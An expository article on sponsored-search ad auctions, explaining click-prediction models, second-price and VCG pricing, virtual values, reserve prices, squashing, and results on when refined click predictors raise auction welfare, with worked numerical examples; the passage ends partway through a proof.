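# Whether better click prediction makes revenue-weighted ranking more efficient

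## Ad auctions, feeds and predicted clicks

Sponsored search is the sale of advertising space next to web search results. Each advertiser states in advance the most it will pay for a click, called its bid, and pays only when someone clicks. When a person types a query, the search engine multiplies each bid by its prediction of how likely that person is to click the ad. It then ranks the ads by this product to decide which to show and in what order. The predictions come from a machine-learning model, which companies constantly work to improve. Those improvements may affect the market as a whole differently from how they affect the company.

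The earliest ad auctions did not use click predictions. GoTo, which later became part of Yahoo, began selling search ads by the click in 1997. It ranked them by bid alone and charged each advertiser its own bid. Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz (2024) describe the cycle that followed in *Pure-Strategy Equilibrium in the Generalized First-Price Auction*. Advertisers outbid one another by a cent at a time until one dropped to a low bid, its rival dropped too, and bids began rising again. In 2002, Google began ranking ads by bid times the estimated probability of a click and charging each advertiser the smallest bid that would have kept its place. Amazon, Instacart, app stores and hotel-booking sites now use this format, called the generalized second-price auction.

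### The position auction

Economists model the sale of ad slots on a page as a position auction, in which higher slots attract more clicks. In *Refine Predictions Ad Infinitum?*, Sundararajan and Talgam-Cohen (2018) prove a theorem about how better predictions affect these auctions. They write the chance of a click as the ad's relevance multiplied by a factor that depends on the slot. Relevance is the probability that a user clicks the ad when shown it, apart from the effect of its position. An ad with a relevance of 10% is clicked 5% of the time in a slot whose factor is half that of the top slot.

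Each advertiser also has a value per click, roughly the chance that a visitor buys something multiplied by the profit on the sale. The search engine cannot observe either factor, so it has to rely on the bid. The ad's realised value is its relevance times its value per click, which is what one showing in the top slot is worth to the advertiser on average.

The ad with the higher bid can be worth less per showing. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022), an account of the click model behind Google's search ads, illustrates predicted click rates with the query "yarn for sale", giving 15.3% for one shop (A) and 10.4% for another (B). If we treat these rates as relevances and assume that a click is worth 100 cents to A and 125 cents to B, B can afford the higher bid. But one showing of A's ad is worth 15.3 cents, compared with 13.0 cents for B's, because people click A's ad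 more often.

Ranking by value puts the ad with the highest realised value in the top slot, the next highest in the slot below, and so on. This order maximises auction welfare, which is the total realised value of all the ads shown, with each slot's effect taken into account. For example, if the page has a second slot with half the clicks of the first, welfare is 15.3 + 6.5 = 21.8 cents per page with A above B, and 13.0 + 7.65 = 20.65 cents with B above A. An auction is more efficient the more welfare it produces. Revenue is the part of welfare that the platform collects, and advertisers keep the rest, so for a given ranking a change in price only moves money between them.

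Advertisers can receive a substantial share of auction welfare. In *Online Ad Auctions*, Varian (2009), who worked at Google, used a sample of its auction data to estimate how many clicks each advertiser would lose, and how much money it would save, by halving its bid. Assuming that advertisers would not have gained by doing so, he estimated that their paid clicks were worth between 2 and 2.3 times what they spent. This implies that Google collected between 43% and 50% of auction welfare.

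A platform can therefore earn more in either of two ways, by enlarging the total or by taking a bigger share of it, and the order of ads that brings in the most revenue need not be the order that creates the most value. (The revenue-maximising order replaces the value per click with a "virtual value", which is the value minus a deduction that depends on how values vary among advertisers.)

### Why the winner pays according to the runner-up

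Ranking by value requires knowing what a click is worth to each advertiser. Only the advertiser knows this, and it will not reveal it if doing so raises its bill. When there is one slot, the second-price rule solves this problem, because an advertiser can do no better than to bid what a click is worth to it, whatever its rivals bid. The winner's price per click is the runner-up's score divided by the winner's own relevance, which is the lowest bid that would still have won. For shop A, which values a click at 100 cents, that is 13.0 cents divided by 0.153, or about 85 cents. A's bid determines whether it wins but does not affect the price. A bid of 90 cents would win at the same 85 cents, while a bid of 80 would lose, and A would miss clicks worth more to it than their price. If the runner-up's score had been 16 cents, A would have needed to bid about 105 cents to win and would have lost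 about 5 cents on each click.

The table compares the two ranking rules for the yarn query, assuming a single slot and truthful bids. When ads are ranked by bid alone, the winner pays the next-highest bid.

| Ranking rule | Winner | Price per click | Auction welfare per showing | Revenue per showing | Kept by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By bid alone | B | 100 cents | 13.0 cents | 10.4 cents | 2.6 cents |
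| By bid times relevance | A | 85 cents | 15.3 cents | 13.0 cents | 2.3 cents |

The argument no longer holds exactly with several slots. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) gives a counterexample with three equally relevant advertisers who value a click at 10, 4 and 2 dollars. The top slot receives 200 clicks an hour and the next one 199. If everyone bids truthfully, the first advertiser pays 4 dollars a click and gains 1,200 dollars an hour. If it bids 3 dollars instead, it drops to the lower slot and gets one fewer click an hour, but it pays only 2 dollars a click and gains 1,592 dollars an hour.

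The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction restores the incentive by charging each advertiser the value the others lose because of its presence. In this example, the top advertiser deprives the second of one click worth 4 dollars and the third of 199 clicks worth 2 dollars each, so it pays 402 dollars, keeps 1,598, and no longer gains by moving down.

Search engines have mostly used the generalized second-price auction rather than VCG. Edelman and colleagues showed that this auction has an equilibrium, meaning a set of bids that no advertiser wants to change, with the same positions and payments as VCG. Sundararajan and Talgam-Cohen analyse truthful auctions and expect their results to carry over to the generalized second-price auction because of this equilibrium. That seems reasonable for a stable market with experienced bidders, but less so when advertisers are still experimenting.

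The score is also a simplification. *About Ad Rank*, Google's public guide for advertisers, lists six factors: the bid, the quality of the ad and its landing page, minimum thresholds, the closeness of the competition, the context of the search, and the expected effect of extras such as a phone number. The expected click rate is one of several components of quality.

### What a click predictor learns from

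A click predictor takes a description of the query, the ad and the context in which the ad is shown, and returns the probability that the user will click. The one Anil and colleagues describe has billions of weights and learns from more than a hundred billion logged examples, each recording an ad, a query and whether the user clicked. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the logistic loss, a penalty for assigning a low probability to what happened. If the user clicks, the penalty is 2.30 for a prediction of 10% and 0.69 for a prediction of 50%. If the user does not click, the penalties are 0.11 and 0.69. Over many showings, the average penalty is lowest when the prediction equals the true frequency of clicks, so one can read the output as a probability.

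How often people click on an ad changes as tastes shift and advertisers come and go, so Google's model goes through the log once in chronological order and keeps learning as new clicks arrive. *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation and Auction Scoring* (Kurian, Sardashti and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google trains thousands of ad models a year. A new model works through many months of history in a couple of days on 64 to 256 specialised chips, then needs only one to four chips to keep up with fresh data. Other companies are broadening the data their models learn from. For example, Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes ad-ranking models that learn from the sequence of a person's past actions.

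The click log is an imperfect measure of relevance. Ads low on the page get few clicks however well they fit the query, so Google's engineers split their model into one part for the quality of the ad and another for its placement and appearance. These parts correspond to the economists' relevance and slot effect. The log also covers only the ads that the system selected to show. Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lost in the Funnel*, a study from Microsoft's advertising business, that a missing click doesn't necessarily mean the ad was irrelevant, because the user may never have looked at it.

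### What "better" can mean

A company that announces a better click predictor could mean several things, including that the predictor uses finer categories. In an example from Sundararajan and Talgam-Cohen, two pizzerias, one in San Francisco and one in San Jose, compete for one slot. If the search engine can tell only that the user is in the Bay Area, it gives both ads a relevance of 75%. Once it can identify the user's city, the local pizzeria's relevance becomes 100% and the distant one's 50%. Users are equally likely to be in either city, so each pizzeria's relevance still averages 75%. The coarse prediction was therefore correct as an average over cases that the finer one separates.

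If a click is worth 100 cents to each pizzeria and the platform ranks by value, learning the city raises auction welfare from 75 to 100 cents per showing, because the local pizzeria then always wins. But revenue falls from 75 to 50 cents, because the runner-up becomes a weaker competitor.

"Better" can also mean lower error, which engineers measure in more than one way. A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about one in ten of the ads given a 10% chance of a click gets one. Another measure depends only on the order of predictions within a query, and counts how often an ad the user clicked had a higher prediction than one the user passed over. Anil and colleagues treat a gain of 0.1% on a measure of this second kind as significant, and doubling the number of hidden layers in their network brought only 0.13%.

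*An Audio-centric Multi-task Learning Framework for Streaming Ads Targeting on Spotify* (2025) notes that good ordering does not guarantee correct probabilities. An auction needs both because it multiplies the probability by a bid. In the yarn shop example, a model that predicted 12.5% for A and 10.4% for B would order their click rates correctly, but A would score 12.5 cents against B's 13.0, and the slot would go to the wrong shop. Average accuracy can hide errors in individual predictions. Anil and colleagues found that two copies of a deep model with the same design and training data could be equally accurate overall while their predictions for individual ads differed by as much as 20%.

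Finer categories can also increase error, because a very narrow category contains few past examples and its estimated click rate may be far off. Sundararajan and Talgam-Cohen acknowledge this problem but assume it does not arise.

Finally, "better" can mean a closer match to what people want. A model could predict clicks perfectly and still be a poor guide to what is useful, because a click is only a measurable stand-in for usefulness. Somani and colleagues at Microsoft work with a model that instead predicts whether an ad would count as relevant to a query under written criteria, whether or not anyone sees or clicks the ad. Replacing clicks with a target like this might serve users better, but it would probably make the model worse at forecasting clicks.

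Published results seldom separate these meanings. Meta (2026) credits a new ad-ranking model on Instagram with 3% more conversions (purchases and other actions advertisers want) and a 5% higher click-through rate among targeted users. These figures are good evidence that the model helped advertisers, but they don't show whether the gain came from finer distinctions or smaller errors, and they don't measure the benefit to users.

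### Whose welfare

Social media feeds have no bids, but they rank posts by much the same multiplication, with the platform's weight on an action replacing the advertiser's value for a click. X, for example, predicts how likely a user is to engage with each post and combines those probabilities using weights. It published its ranking code in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026).

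The standard auction model defines welfare as the sum of what advertisers and the platform gain, without counting users' own gains or losses. Users enter the model only through their probability of clicking and the profit they might bring. If someone searches for yarn and buys some, the model counts the shop's margin but not the buyer's enjoyment of knitting. It also ignores the time wasted when a user clicks an ad, finds nothing suitable and goes back. *Ranking and Tradeoffs in Sponsored Search Auctions* (Roberts, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2013) names the user as one of three parties whose interests the ranking has to balance, alongside the advertisers and the publisher.

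Athey and Ellison (2009), in *Position Auctions with Consumer Search*, object to this omission. In their model, a user gains when an ad meets a need but loses something with every click, so a fruitless click leaves the user worse off. They also find that weighting bids by click rates can reward misleading or overly broad ad text. This can happen because, under the second-price rule, Shop A's price per click times its click rate always equals B's score, 13 cents per showing. If vaguer wording brings A more clicks, A pays nothing extra for them, but the users who make those clicks may well be worse off.

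Platforms have some reason to care about user welfare, meaning what users gain or lose from what they are shown. Varian supposes that people who have bad experiences with ads will click fewer of them later, and he gives this as a reason for search engines to consider ad quality as well as bids and click rates. The link is indirect, though, and its strength has to be measured. User welfare also has no agreed unit. Needs met, time saved and survey answers are all possible measures, and they can give different results.

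If a platform ranks for revenue, does a better predictor also serve welfare, and whose?

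## Ranking by value and ranking by virtual value

A platform that knew what a click was worth to each advertiser would earn the most by ranking ads by value, because it could charge each advertiser the full value of its clicks and collect all of the auction welfare. In practice it sees only bids, and advertisers bid honestly only if doing so leaves them some profit. The profit the platform must leave them depends on which ads it shows, so the ranking that earns the most can differ from the most efficient one.

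### One buyer and a posted price

The reasoning is easiest to follow without an auction. Suppose a platform has plenty of clicks to sell to 100 advertisers. One values a click at 1 cent, another at 2 cents, and so on up to 100 cents. The platform knows these values but not which advertiser has which, so it posts one price. At 70 cents, 31 advertisers buy a click each, and revenue is 2,170 cents. At 69 cents, one more advertiser buys, but the other 31 each pay a cent less, so revenue rises by 69 − 31 = 38 cents, to 2,208.

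Serving the advertiser who values a click at 69 cents therefore adds 69 cents to welfare but only 38 cents to revenue. The other 31 cents go to advertisers with higher values, who also get the lower price. Economists call this deduction the information rent, because advertisers get it by knowing something the platform doesn't, and the remainder the virtual value. Virtual values can be negative. Cutting the price from 40 to 39 cents would add one sale at 39 cents but lose a cent on each of 61 others, so the advertiser who values a click at 39 cents has a virtual value of −22 cents. The virtual value reaches zero at 50 cents, and no price earns more revenue than 50 cents.

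The general formula comes from the same comparison. Let F(v) be the probability that a buyer's value is below v, and let f(v) be the density, so that the value falls in a small step of width dv with probability f(v)dv. Lowering the price by dv, to v, adds a sale at price v with probability f(v)dv. It also gives up dv with probability 1 − F(v), the chance that the buyer would have bought anyway. Dividing the net gain by the probability of the extra sale gives:

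virtual value = v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v)

The fraction is the information rent. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, then F(v) = v and f(v) = 1, so the information rent is 1 − v and the virtual value is 2v − 1.

The information rent at a given value generally differs from what an advertiser with that value keeps, but the two are equal on average. With values uniform between 0 and 1 and a price of 0.5, an advertiser who values a click at 0.9 keeps 0.4, although the information rent at 0.9 is only 0.1. Averaged over all values, counting zero where there is no sale, both amounts are 1/8. The platform collects 1/4 on average, so welfare is 3/8.

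### Myerson's lemma

The economist Roger Myerson proved in 1981 that the same deduction applies in an auction, even though the price there depends on what rivals bid. According to Myerson's lemma, the expected revenue of a truthful auction equals its expected virtual surplus, which is the total virtual value of the winners. In a position auction, each ad shown contributes the product of its slot's factor, its relevance and its virtual value.

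The proof starts from what an advertiser could gain by imitating another. An advertiser who values a click at 80 cents could bid 79. It would then get the same clicks for the same payment as an advertiser whose value was 79, but each click would be worth a cent more to it. A truthful auction must therefore leave it better off than the 79-cent advertiser by at least a cent for each of those clicks, or it would bid 79. Adding up these gains in very small steps from a value of zero shows that an advertiser keeps the sum of the clicks it would have received at every lower value. *Characterizing Optimal Adword Auctions* (Iyengar and Kumar, 2006) therefore writes the advertiser's payment as the value of its clicks minus this sum, plus or minus a constant that is zero if an advertiser with no value for clicks neither pays nor gains. Granting a click at value v thus reduces what the platform collects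 whenever the advertiser's true value is higher, which has probability 1 − F(v). Dividing this probability by the density f(v) gives the same information rent as before.

Expected revenue therefore depends only on which ads get which slots. A platform can choose the ranking first and then work out the prices that make truthful bidding worthwhile. To maximise revenue, it ranks ads by relevance times virtual value and leaves out any ad whose virtual value is negative.

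This works if the virtual value never falls as the value rises, a property economists call regularity. Without it, an advertiser could lose its place by bidding more, so bidding truthfully would no longer always be its best strategy. Myerson's remedy, called ironing, flattens the virtual value over the stretches where it falls.

The monotone hazard rate is a stricter property. It requires that the information rent, which is the inverse of the hazard rate f(v) / (1 − F(v)), never rise as the value rises. The uniform distribution has this property because its rent falls steadily, and the exponential because its rent is constant.

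Sundararajan and Talgam-Cohen give an example of a regular distribution without a monotone hazard rate, F(v) = 1 − 1/v for values v ≥ 1. A buyer accepts a price of v with probability 1/v, so expected revenue is 1 at every price. The information rent equals the value, so the virtual value is always zero. Values in real markets may also lack a monotone hazard rate. Roberts and colleagues point out that the lognormal distribution lacks one, and researchers have fitted that distribution to data from a Yahoo search query.

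### Reserve prices

A reserve price is the lowest bid a platform will accept. Leaving out ads with negative virtual values amounts to setting a reserve at the value where the virtual value is zero, which is 0.5 for values uniform between 0 and 1. The platform then sometimes leaves a slot empty even though an advertiser would have paid for it, but it collects more from advertisers with high values when competition is weak.

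*Revenue Optimization in the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Thompson and Leyton-Brown, 2013) proved that with one slot and values from a common regular distribution, the revenue-maximising auction sets the same reserve per click for every advertiser, however relevant its ad, because relevance multiplies the virtual value but can't change its sign. The optimal reserve doesn't depend on the number of competitors either, as *Optimal Auction Design in a Multi-unit Environment* (Edelman and Schwarz) showed for search auctions.

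If all ads are equally relevant and their values come from the same regular distribution, the two rankings differ only in which ads they exclude. A higher value means a virtual value at least as high, and multiplying every score by the same relevance doesn't change the order. Take two ads with a relevance of 1, uniform values and a single slot. Without a reserve, the winner's value averages 2/3 and its payment averages 1/3. A reserve of 0.5 raises average revenue to 5/12 but lowers average welfare to 7/12, because the slot stays empty in the quarter of cases where both values are below 0.5. Otherwise, the ad with the higher value wins, as it does without a reserve.

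### When relevance differs

When ads differ in relevance, the two rankings can put different ads first. The table shows two ads competing for one slot, with values distributed uniformly between 0 and 1.

| | Ad 1 | Ad 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Value per click | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Realised value | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Information rent | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Virtual value | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Relevance times virtual value | 0.32 | 0.48 |

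Ranking by value shows ad 1. Ranking by virtual value shows ad 2 instead, which lowers welfare by 0.02. Ad 1 has the higher realised value because of its relevance, but its value per click is only moderate. If the platform let ad 1 win with a value of 0.7, its advertiser could also win by bidding 0.7 when a click was worth much more to them.

In this auction, the platform earns less by ranking for revenue. Ad 2 pays the lowest bid that would still have won, about 0.77 per click, which is 0.46 per showing. Under value ranking, ad 1 would have paid 0.675 per click, or 0.54 per showing. Revenue ranking earns more in other auctions, such as one where ad 1's value is 0.9. Ad 1 then wins under both rules, but under revenue ranking it needs a bid of 0.80 to beat ad 2's score of 0.48, so its payment per showing rises from 0.54 to 0.64. By Myerson's lemma, such gains outweigh the losses on average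 over all the advertisers' possible values.

These averages are easy to calculate for the two ads, keeping their relevances at 0.8 and 0.6 and letting both values vary independently.

| Ranking rule | Auction welfare per showing | Revenue per showing |
|---|---|---|
| By value, no reserve | 0.475 | 0.225 |
| By value, reserve of 0.5 | 0.415 | 0.289 |
| By virtual value | 0.413 | 0.294 |

Nearly all of the change comes from the reserve, which raises revenue by 28% and lowers welfare by 13%. Changing the order as well raises revenue by less than 2% and lowers welfare by less than 1%, because the two orders disagree in only about 5% of showings. The proportions would differ in a real market, but this simple example of two ads with uniformly distributed values suggests that a revenue-seeking platform may reduce efficiency more by leaving slots empty than by filling them with the wrong ads.

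### Mixing welfare and revenue

A platform may not want to maximize its revenue today, because advertisers who keep little of what their clicks are worth have less reason to stay. Sundararajan and Talgam-Cohen argue that revenue in the auction model is only short-term, and that search engines also have a long-run interest in a healthy ad market.

Suppose the platform maximises a weighted sum of welfare and revenue, with a weight of 1 − alpha on welfare and alpha on revenue, where alpha is between 0 and 1. Welfare is revenue plus advertisers' gains, so the platform is maximising revenue plus (1 − alpha) times advertisers' gains. If alpha is 0.25, the platform values a dollar of advertisers' gains as much as 75 cents of its own revenue.

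The best ranking for such a platform follows from Myerson's lemma. In the top slot, an ad contributes its relevance times its value to welfare. Its average contribution to revenue is its relevance times the difference between its value and its information rent. Weighting the two contributions and adding them gives:

score = relevance × (value − alpha × information rent)

The part in brackets is the alpha-virtual value. Giving the more visible of two slots to the ad with the higher score never lowers the total. The platform therefore maximizes the total by ranking ads from highest to lowest score and leaving out those with negative scores. If the distribution is regular, a higher value never lowers an ad's score, so there are prices that make truthful bidding optimal.

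Sundararajan and Talgam-Cohen prove that no other truthful auction does better for the chosen mix. The rule is value ranking when alpha is 0 and revenue ranking when alpha is 1. A platform that would rather set a revenue target can use the same family of rules to find the highest-welfare ranking that meets it.

In the example above, ad 1 scores 0.56 − 0.24 alpha and ad 2 scores 0.54 − 0.06 alpha. The scores are equal at an alpha of 1/9, so a platform that values a dollar kept by advertisers at less than about 89 cents shows ad 2. The order changes at such a low alpha because the realised values are close. If ad 1's value were 0.75, its realised value would be 0.60 and it would rank first up to an alpha of 3/7.

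The reserve also depends on alpha. With uniform values, the alpha-virtual value is zero at alpha / (1 + alpha), so the reserve is 0.1 when alpha is 1/9, about 0.33 when alpha is 0.5, and 0.5 when the platform maximizes only revenue.

### Squashing

To rank by virtual value, a platform needs to know the whole distribution of advertisers' values. Roberts and colleagues doubt this is feasible in practice, and researchers have looked for simpler rules with a similar effect.

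In 2007, Lahaie and Pennock proposed ranking ads by the bid times relevance raised to a power between 0 and 1, a method known as squashing. A power of 1 gives the usual ranking by bid times relevance, and a power of 0 ignores relevance and ranks by bid alone. Intermediate powers shrink the advantage of highly relevant ads. In the example, ad 2 overtakes ad 1 once the power drops below about 0.87. Yahoo used squashing, and The Register (2010) quoted an explanation that compared it to a golf handicap, which makes an uneven contest more competitive. The strongest ads then have to pay more to keep their positions. (Squashing can also improve efficiency when click predictions are uncertain, as Lahaie and McAfee, in *Efficient Ranking in Sponsored Search*, show.)

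Squashing can't reproduce the revenue-maximising order exactly. Thompson and Leyton-Brown report that Lahaie and Pennock proved this for squashing and every other way of adjusting the relevance scores. Iyengar and Kumar had already given an example in which the revenue-maximising auction doesn't rank ads by bid times a fixed weight.

The two ads with relevances of 0.8 and 0.6 illustrate why. If their values are 0.60 and 0.66, their revenue scores are 0.16 and 0.192, so ad 2 should win. If their values are 0.90 and 0.99, the scores are 0.64 and 0.588, so ad 1 should win. Ad 2's value is 10% higher than ad 1's in both cases, so any rule that multiplies each bid by a fixed weight must choose the same winner both times. The revenue-maximising rule chooses different winners because information rent is smaller relative to value when values are high.

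Lahaie and Pennock also ran simulations with values and relevances modelled on Yahoo data. According to Roberts and colleagues, squashing generally raised revenue and reduced welfare less than requiring a minimum score (bid times relevance) did. The best squashing power depended on how strongly advertisers' values were correlated with their relevance, so a platform would have to measure that correlation to choose well. In later simulations, *Multi-Score Position Auctions* found that squashing only the top slot did better than squashing every slot.

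### Subtracting the reserve from the bid

Roberts and colleagues proposed ranking ads by (bid − reserve) × relevance. Bids just above the reserve then get very low scores, as they do under virtual values. Thompson and Leyton-Brown independently proposed the same rule. They proved that it maximises revenue when there is one slot and values are uniform, because the virtual value, 2v − 1, is then twice v − 0.5. With a reserve of 0.5, the two ads in the example score 0.16 and 0.24, half their scores under virtual values.

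The rule also suits platforms that want a mix of welfare and revenue. For uniform values, the alpha-virtual value is (1 + alpha)(v − r), where the reserve r is alpha / (1 + alpha). Raising the reserve from 0 to 0.5 therefore moves the ranking through every optimal compromise between the two goals. In the example, the order flips at a reserve of 0.1, which corresponds to an alpha of 1/9. The rule is also exact for exponential values, whose information rent is constant, when the reserve equals alpha times that constant. For other distributions, it approximates a curved virtual value function with a straight line.

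Thompson and Leyton-Brown compared several rules for assigning one slot between two ads with relevances of 1 and 0.5 and uniformly distributed values. For each rule, they chose the settings that earned the most revenue.

| Ranking rule | Best settings | Revenue per showing |
|---|---|---|
| Bid × relevance | – | 0.208 |
| Squashing | Power of 0.19 | 0.255 |
| Bid × relevance, with a minimum score | Minimum of 0.375 | 0.279 |
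| Bid × relevance, with a reserve per click | Reserve of 0.549 | 0.316 |
| Squashing, with a reserve per click | Power of 0.32, reserve of 0.505 | 0.322 |
| (Bid − reserve) × relevance | Reserve of 0.5 | 0.323 |

A plain reserve per click captures about 98% of the maximum, and squashing alone captures only 79%. The pattern was similar in simulations with five advertisers, five slots and lognormal values based on confidential Yahoo data. Squashing raised average revenue from 20.5 to 53.3, a reserve per click raised it to 80.1, and subtracting the reserve from the bid raised it to 80.2. Combining squashing with a reserve did slightly better, at 81.1, so subtracting the reserve isn't always the best of the simple rules.

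Thompson and Leyton-Brown found these results puzzling because the major search engines had moved from a flat reserve per click to one that required higher bids from less relevant ads. A minimum score has this effect, but it earned less in every comparison. They think a likely explanation is that search engines were pursuing long-term revenue through goals such as efficiency and user satisfaction. They also say that the companies might have made a mistake, or that the standard auction model might be wrong.

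The theorem that Roberts and colleagues proved compares two uses of the same reserve. A platform can rank by bid times relevance and merely reject bids below the reserve, or it can subtract the reserve from every bid before ranking. Both methods exclude the same advertisers, so any difference in revenue comes from the order. Subtracting the reserve earns more if the reserve r satisfies this condition for every value t at or above r, where φ(t) is the virtual value and φ′(t) is its slope:

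r ≤ t − φ(t) / φ′(t)

For uniform values between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is always 0.5, so the condition holds for every reserve up to the revenue-maximising one. The same is true of exponential values. The condition can fail even when the hazard rate is monotone. One example is Beta(2,2), a hump-shaped distribution between 0 and 1 whose revenue-maximising reserve is about 0.42. The condition fails for reserves above 1/3, although Roberts and colleagues expect subtraction to still earn more in most such cases. The theorem also assumes that advertisers' bids are in equilibrium, and that this equilibrium earns no more than a truthful auction with the same ranking would.

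Because subtraction earns more at a given reserve, a platform can reach the same revenue target with a lower reserve and exclude fewer ads. Roberts and colleagues simulated the trade-off between revenue and welfare with eight advertisers, three slots, and uniform values and relevances. For any given level of welfare, their rule brought in more revenue than squashing or the usual ranking with a reserve. They found essentially the same result with Lahaie and Pennock's model of the Yahoo data, in which values are lognormal and correlated with relevance.

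They then replayed Microsoft's auction logs under the new rule, assuming that advertisers would not change their bids. For a keyword with more than 500 bidders, subtracting the reserve consistently raised revenue. For a keyword with fewer than 10, the usual ranking sometimes earned more, apparently when the reserve matched a common bid and those advertisers had to pay their full bids. Across a week of queries, the new rule gave a better trade-off between revenue and the number of clicks. The researchers could not measure its effect on welfare because they did not know the advertisers' true values.

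## When a sharper prediction raises efficiency

A platform that has chosen a mix of welfare and revenue ranks ads by relevance times alpha-virtual value. Sundararajan and Talgam-Cohen's *Prediction and Welfare in Ad Auctions* shows that when such a platform's click predictor makes finer distinctions, the platform's own mix of welfare and revenue rises or stays the same on average. Auction welfare also rises or stays the same, whatever the advertisers' values turn out to be, if the finer distinctions push competing ads apart in relevance and the values are independent draws from one distribution with a monotone hazard rate. The paper circulated as a preprint in 2013, followed by a conference presentation in 2014 and journal publication in 2016.

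### Refinement

The model treats a predictor as a set of categories. Each category contains pairings of a query with an ad, such as "pizza ad, user in the Bay Area", and every pairing in a category gets the same relevance. A new predictor refines an old one if each new category lies inside a single old category and the new relevances average back to the old one:

old relevance = average of the new relevances within the old category

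The average weights each new category by how often it occurs. In the pizza example, relevances of 1 for local users and 0.5 for distant ones average 0.75 because the two groups are equally common. If only a quarter of users were local, the average would be 0.625. The new predictor would then correct a bias as well as add detail, so it would not count as a refinement.

In *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions*, Badanidiyuru (2026) uses the same idea with categories of users. He notes that a refinement improves a predictor under every penalty that is lowest on average when predictions equal the true probabilities. Logistic loss is one such penalty, and for the pizza ads its average falls from 0.56 to 0.35.

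A model with lower loss does not necessarily refine the one it outperforms. A model that uses the time of day may have a lower loss than one that uses the user's city, but neither refines the other. The theorems cover only a predictor that gains information and keeps all it had before, so they don't apply to every model with lower loss.

### Spread and flipped pairs

The welfare theorem requires a refinement that separates competing ads, as measured by the ratio of their relevances. Let a and b be the new relevances of two ads for a query, and c and d the old ones. The pair is spread if a/b ≥ c/d ≥ 1 or a/b ≤ c/d ≤ 1, so that the ad with the higher relevance still has the higher relevance, by at least as large a factor. The pair is flipped if a/b and c/d lie on opposite sides of 1, with either allowed to equal 1. A refinement is flip-spread if, for every query, every pair of competing ads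 is spread or flipped.

The table shows some possible changes for two ads with old relevances of 0.6 and 0.4, a ratio of 1.5.

| New relevances | Ratio | Type of pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 2.00 | Spread |
| 0.3 and 0.15 | 2.00 | Spread |
| 0.5 and 0.55 | 0.91 | Flipped |
| 0.9 and 0.65 | 1.38 | Neither |

Spread depends on the ratio between relevances because the auction multiplies relevance by a score. Relevances of 0.3 and 0.15 therefore count as spread even though the difference between them has shrunk, while 0.9 and 0.65 do not, even though the difference has grown.

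If the old predictor gives two ads the same relevance, as with the two pizzerias, their old ratio is 1 and any refinement is flip-spread for that pair. When the old relevances differ, the condition is much stricter. Suppose ads with old relevances of 0.6 and 0.4 compete for the same users. Over all those users, the first ad's average relevance must still be 1.5 times the second's. So unless the ratio stays at 1.5 for everyone, it must rise for some users and fall for others. For the refinement to be flip-spread, the ratio must fall to 1 or lower wherever it falls, which means the second ad becomes at least as relevant as the first for those users.

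A split into 0.9 and 0.3 for half the users and 0.3 and 0.5 for the rest meets this requirement, but a split into 0.65 and 0.35 for half and 0.55 and 0.45 for the rest does not, though it looks like an ordinary improvement. Sundararajan and Talgam-Cohen concede that the assumption is "arguably restrictive". It seems plausible when the ads are for similar businesses in different places, and less so when one ad is more popular with nearly everyone.

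### The platform's own objective

A sharper prediction never lowers the platform's chosen mix of welfare and revenue, even without the flip-spread condition or a monotone hazard rate. With advertisers' values held fixed, keeping the old ranking for every user would leave the average total score of the ads shown unchanged, because the new relevances average to the old ones. The new information lets the platform sort the ads by score separately for each kind of user, which can't lower the total. By Myerson's lemma, the expected total score equals the platform's chosen mix.

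For example, suppose the San Francisco pizzeria values a click at 0.9 and the San Jose one at 0.8. If values are distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, their virtual values are 0.8 and 0.6. Without knowing the user's city, a revenue-maximising platform always shows the San Francisco ad, for a score of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60. Once it knows the city, it still shows that ad in San Francisco, where it scores 0.80, but in San Jose it switches to the local ad, which scores 0.60 against the San Francisco ad's 0.40. The average winning score rises from 0.60 to 0.70.

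Fu, Jordan and colleagues had already proved this for revenue alone in *Ad Auctions with Data* (2012). Their proof relies on the fact that the average of the highest scores is at least as large as the highest of the average scores. In a second-price auction with two bidders and no reserve, the price depends on the lower of two amounts, so the inequality is reversed and more information reduces revenue.

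In their example, one advertiser would pay $2 to show an ad to a man and $8 to show it to a woman, and a rival would pay the reverse. Revealing the user's gender weakens competition and lowers the price from $5, the average of the two amounts, to $2. A reserve price of $8 would raise the price to $8, more than making up for the loss.

Fu and colleagues also proved a more general version, in which information can change an advertiser's value in almost any way, not only by multiplying it. A platform with more information can always run the auction it would have run with less, so its best auction can't earn less on average.

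This guarantee assumes that the platform uses the best possible auction. Fu and colleagues found that an ordinary second-price auction with reserve prices can lose revenue when information improves, although the loss is at most a small constant factor for regular distributions. Search engines have used simpler rules than ranking by virtual value, so the guarantee probably holds only approximately for them.

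When alpha is 0, the platform's objective is auction welfare, so every refinement raises welfare on average under value ranking. Badanidiyuru proves the same for VCG auctions when advertisers maximise value minus payments and have no budget limits, but finds that such guarantees are rare when software bids towards other goals.

When alpha is above 0, the platform's objective can diverge from welfare. A revenue-seeking platform gains on average from every refinement, even if the refinement lowers welfare, so it has no incentive of its own to withhold harmful ones. The welfare theorem identifies refinements that do not lower welfare.

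### Why welfare rises

The welfare theorem holds for any user and any set of advertisers' values, not just on average. The platform's auction produces at least as much welfare with the new relevances as with the old ones. In both cases, welfare is measured using the new relevances because they describe that user more accurately. The proof has three steps.

With a monotone hazard rate, the information rent is a smaller share of higher values. For uniform values, the rent is two thirds of a value of 0.6 but only a ninth of a value of 0.9. These values differ by a factor of 1.5, while their virtual values, 0.2 and 0.8, differ by a factor of 4. With alpha at 0.5, the alpha-virtual values are 0.4 and 0.85, which differ by a factor of about 2.1. For any alpha, subtracting the rent preserves or increases the ratio of the higher value to the lower one.

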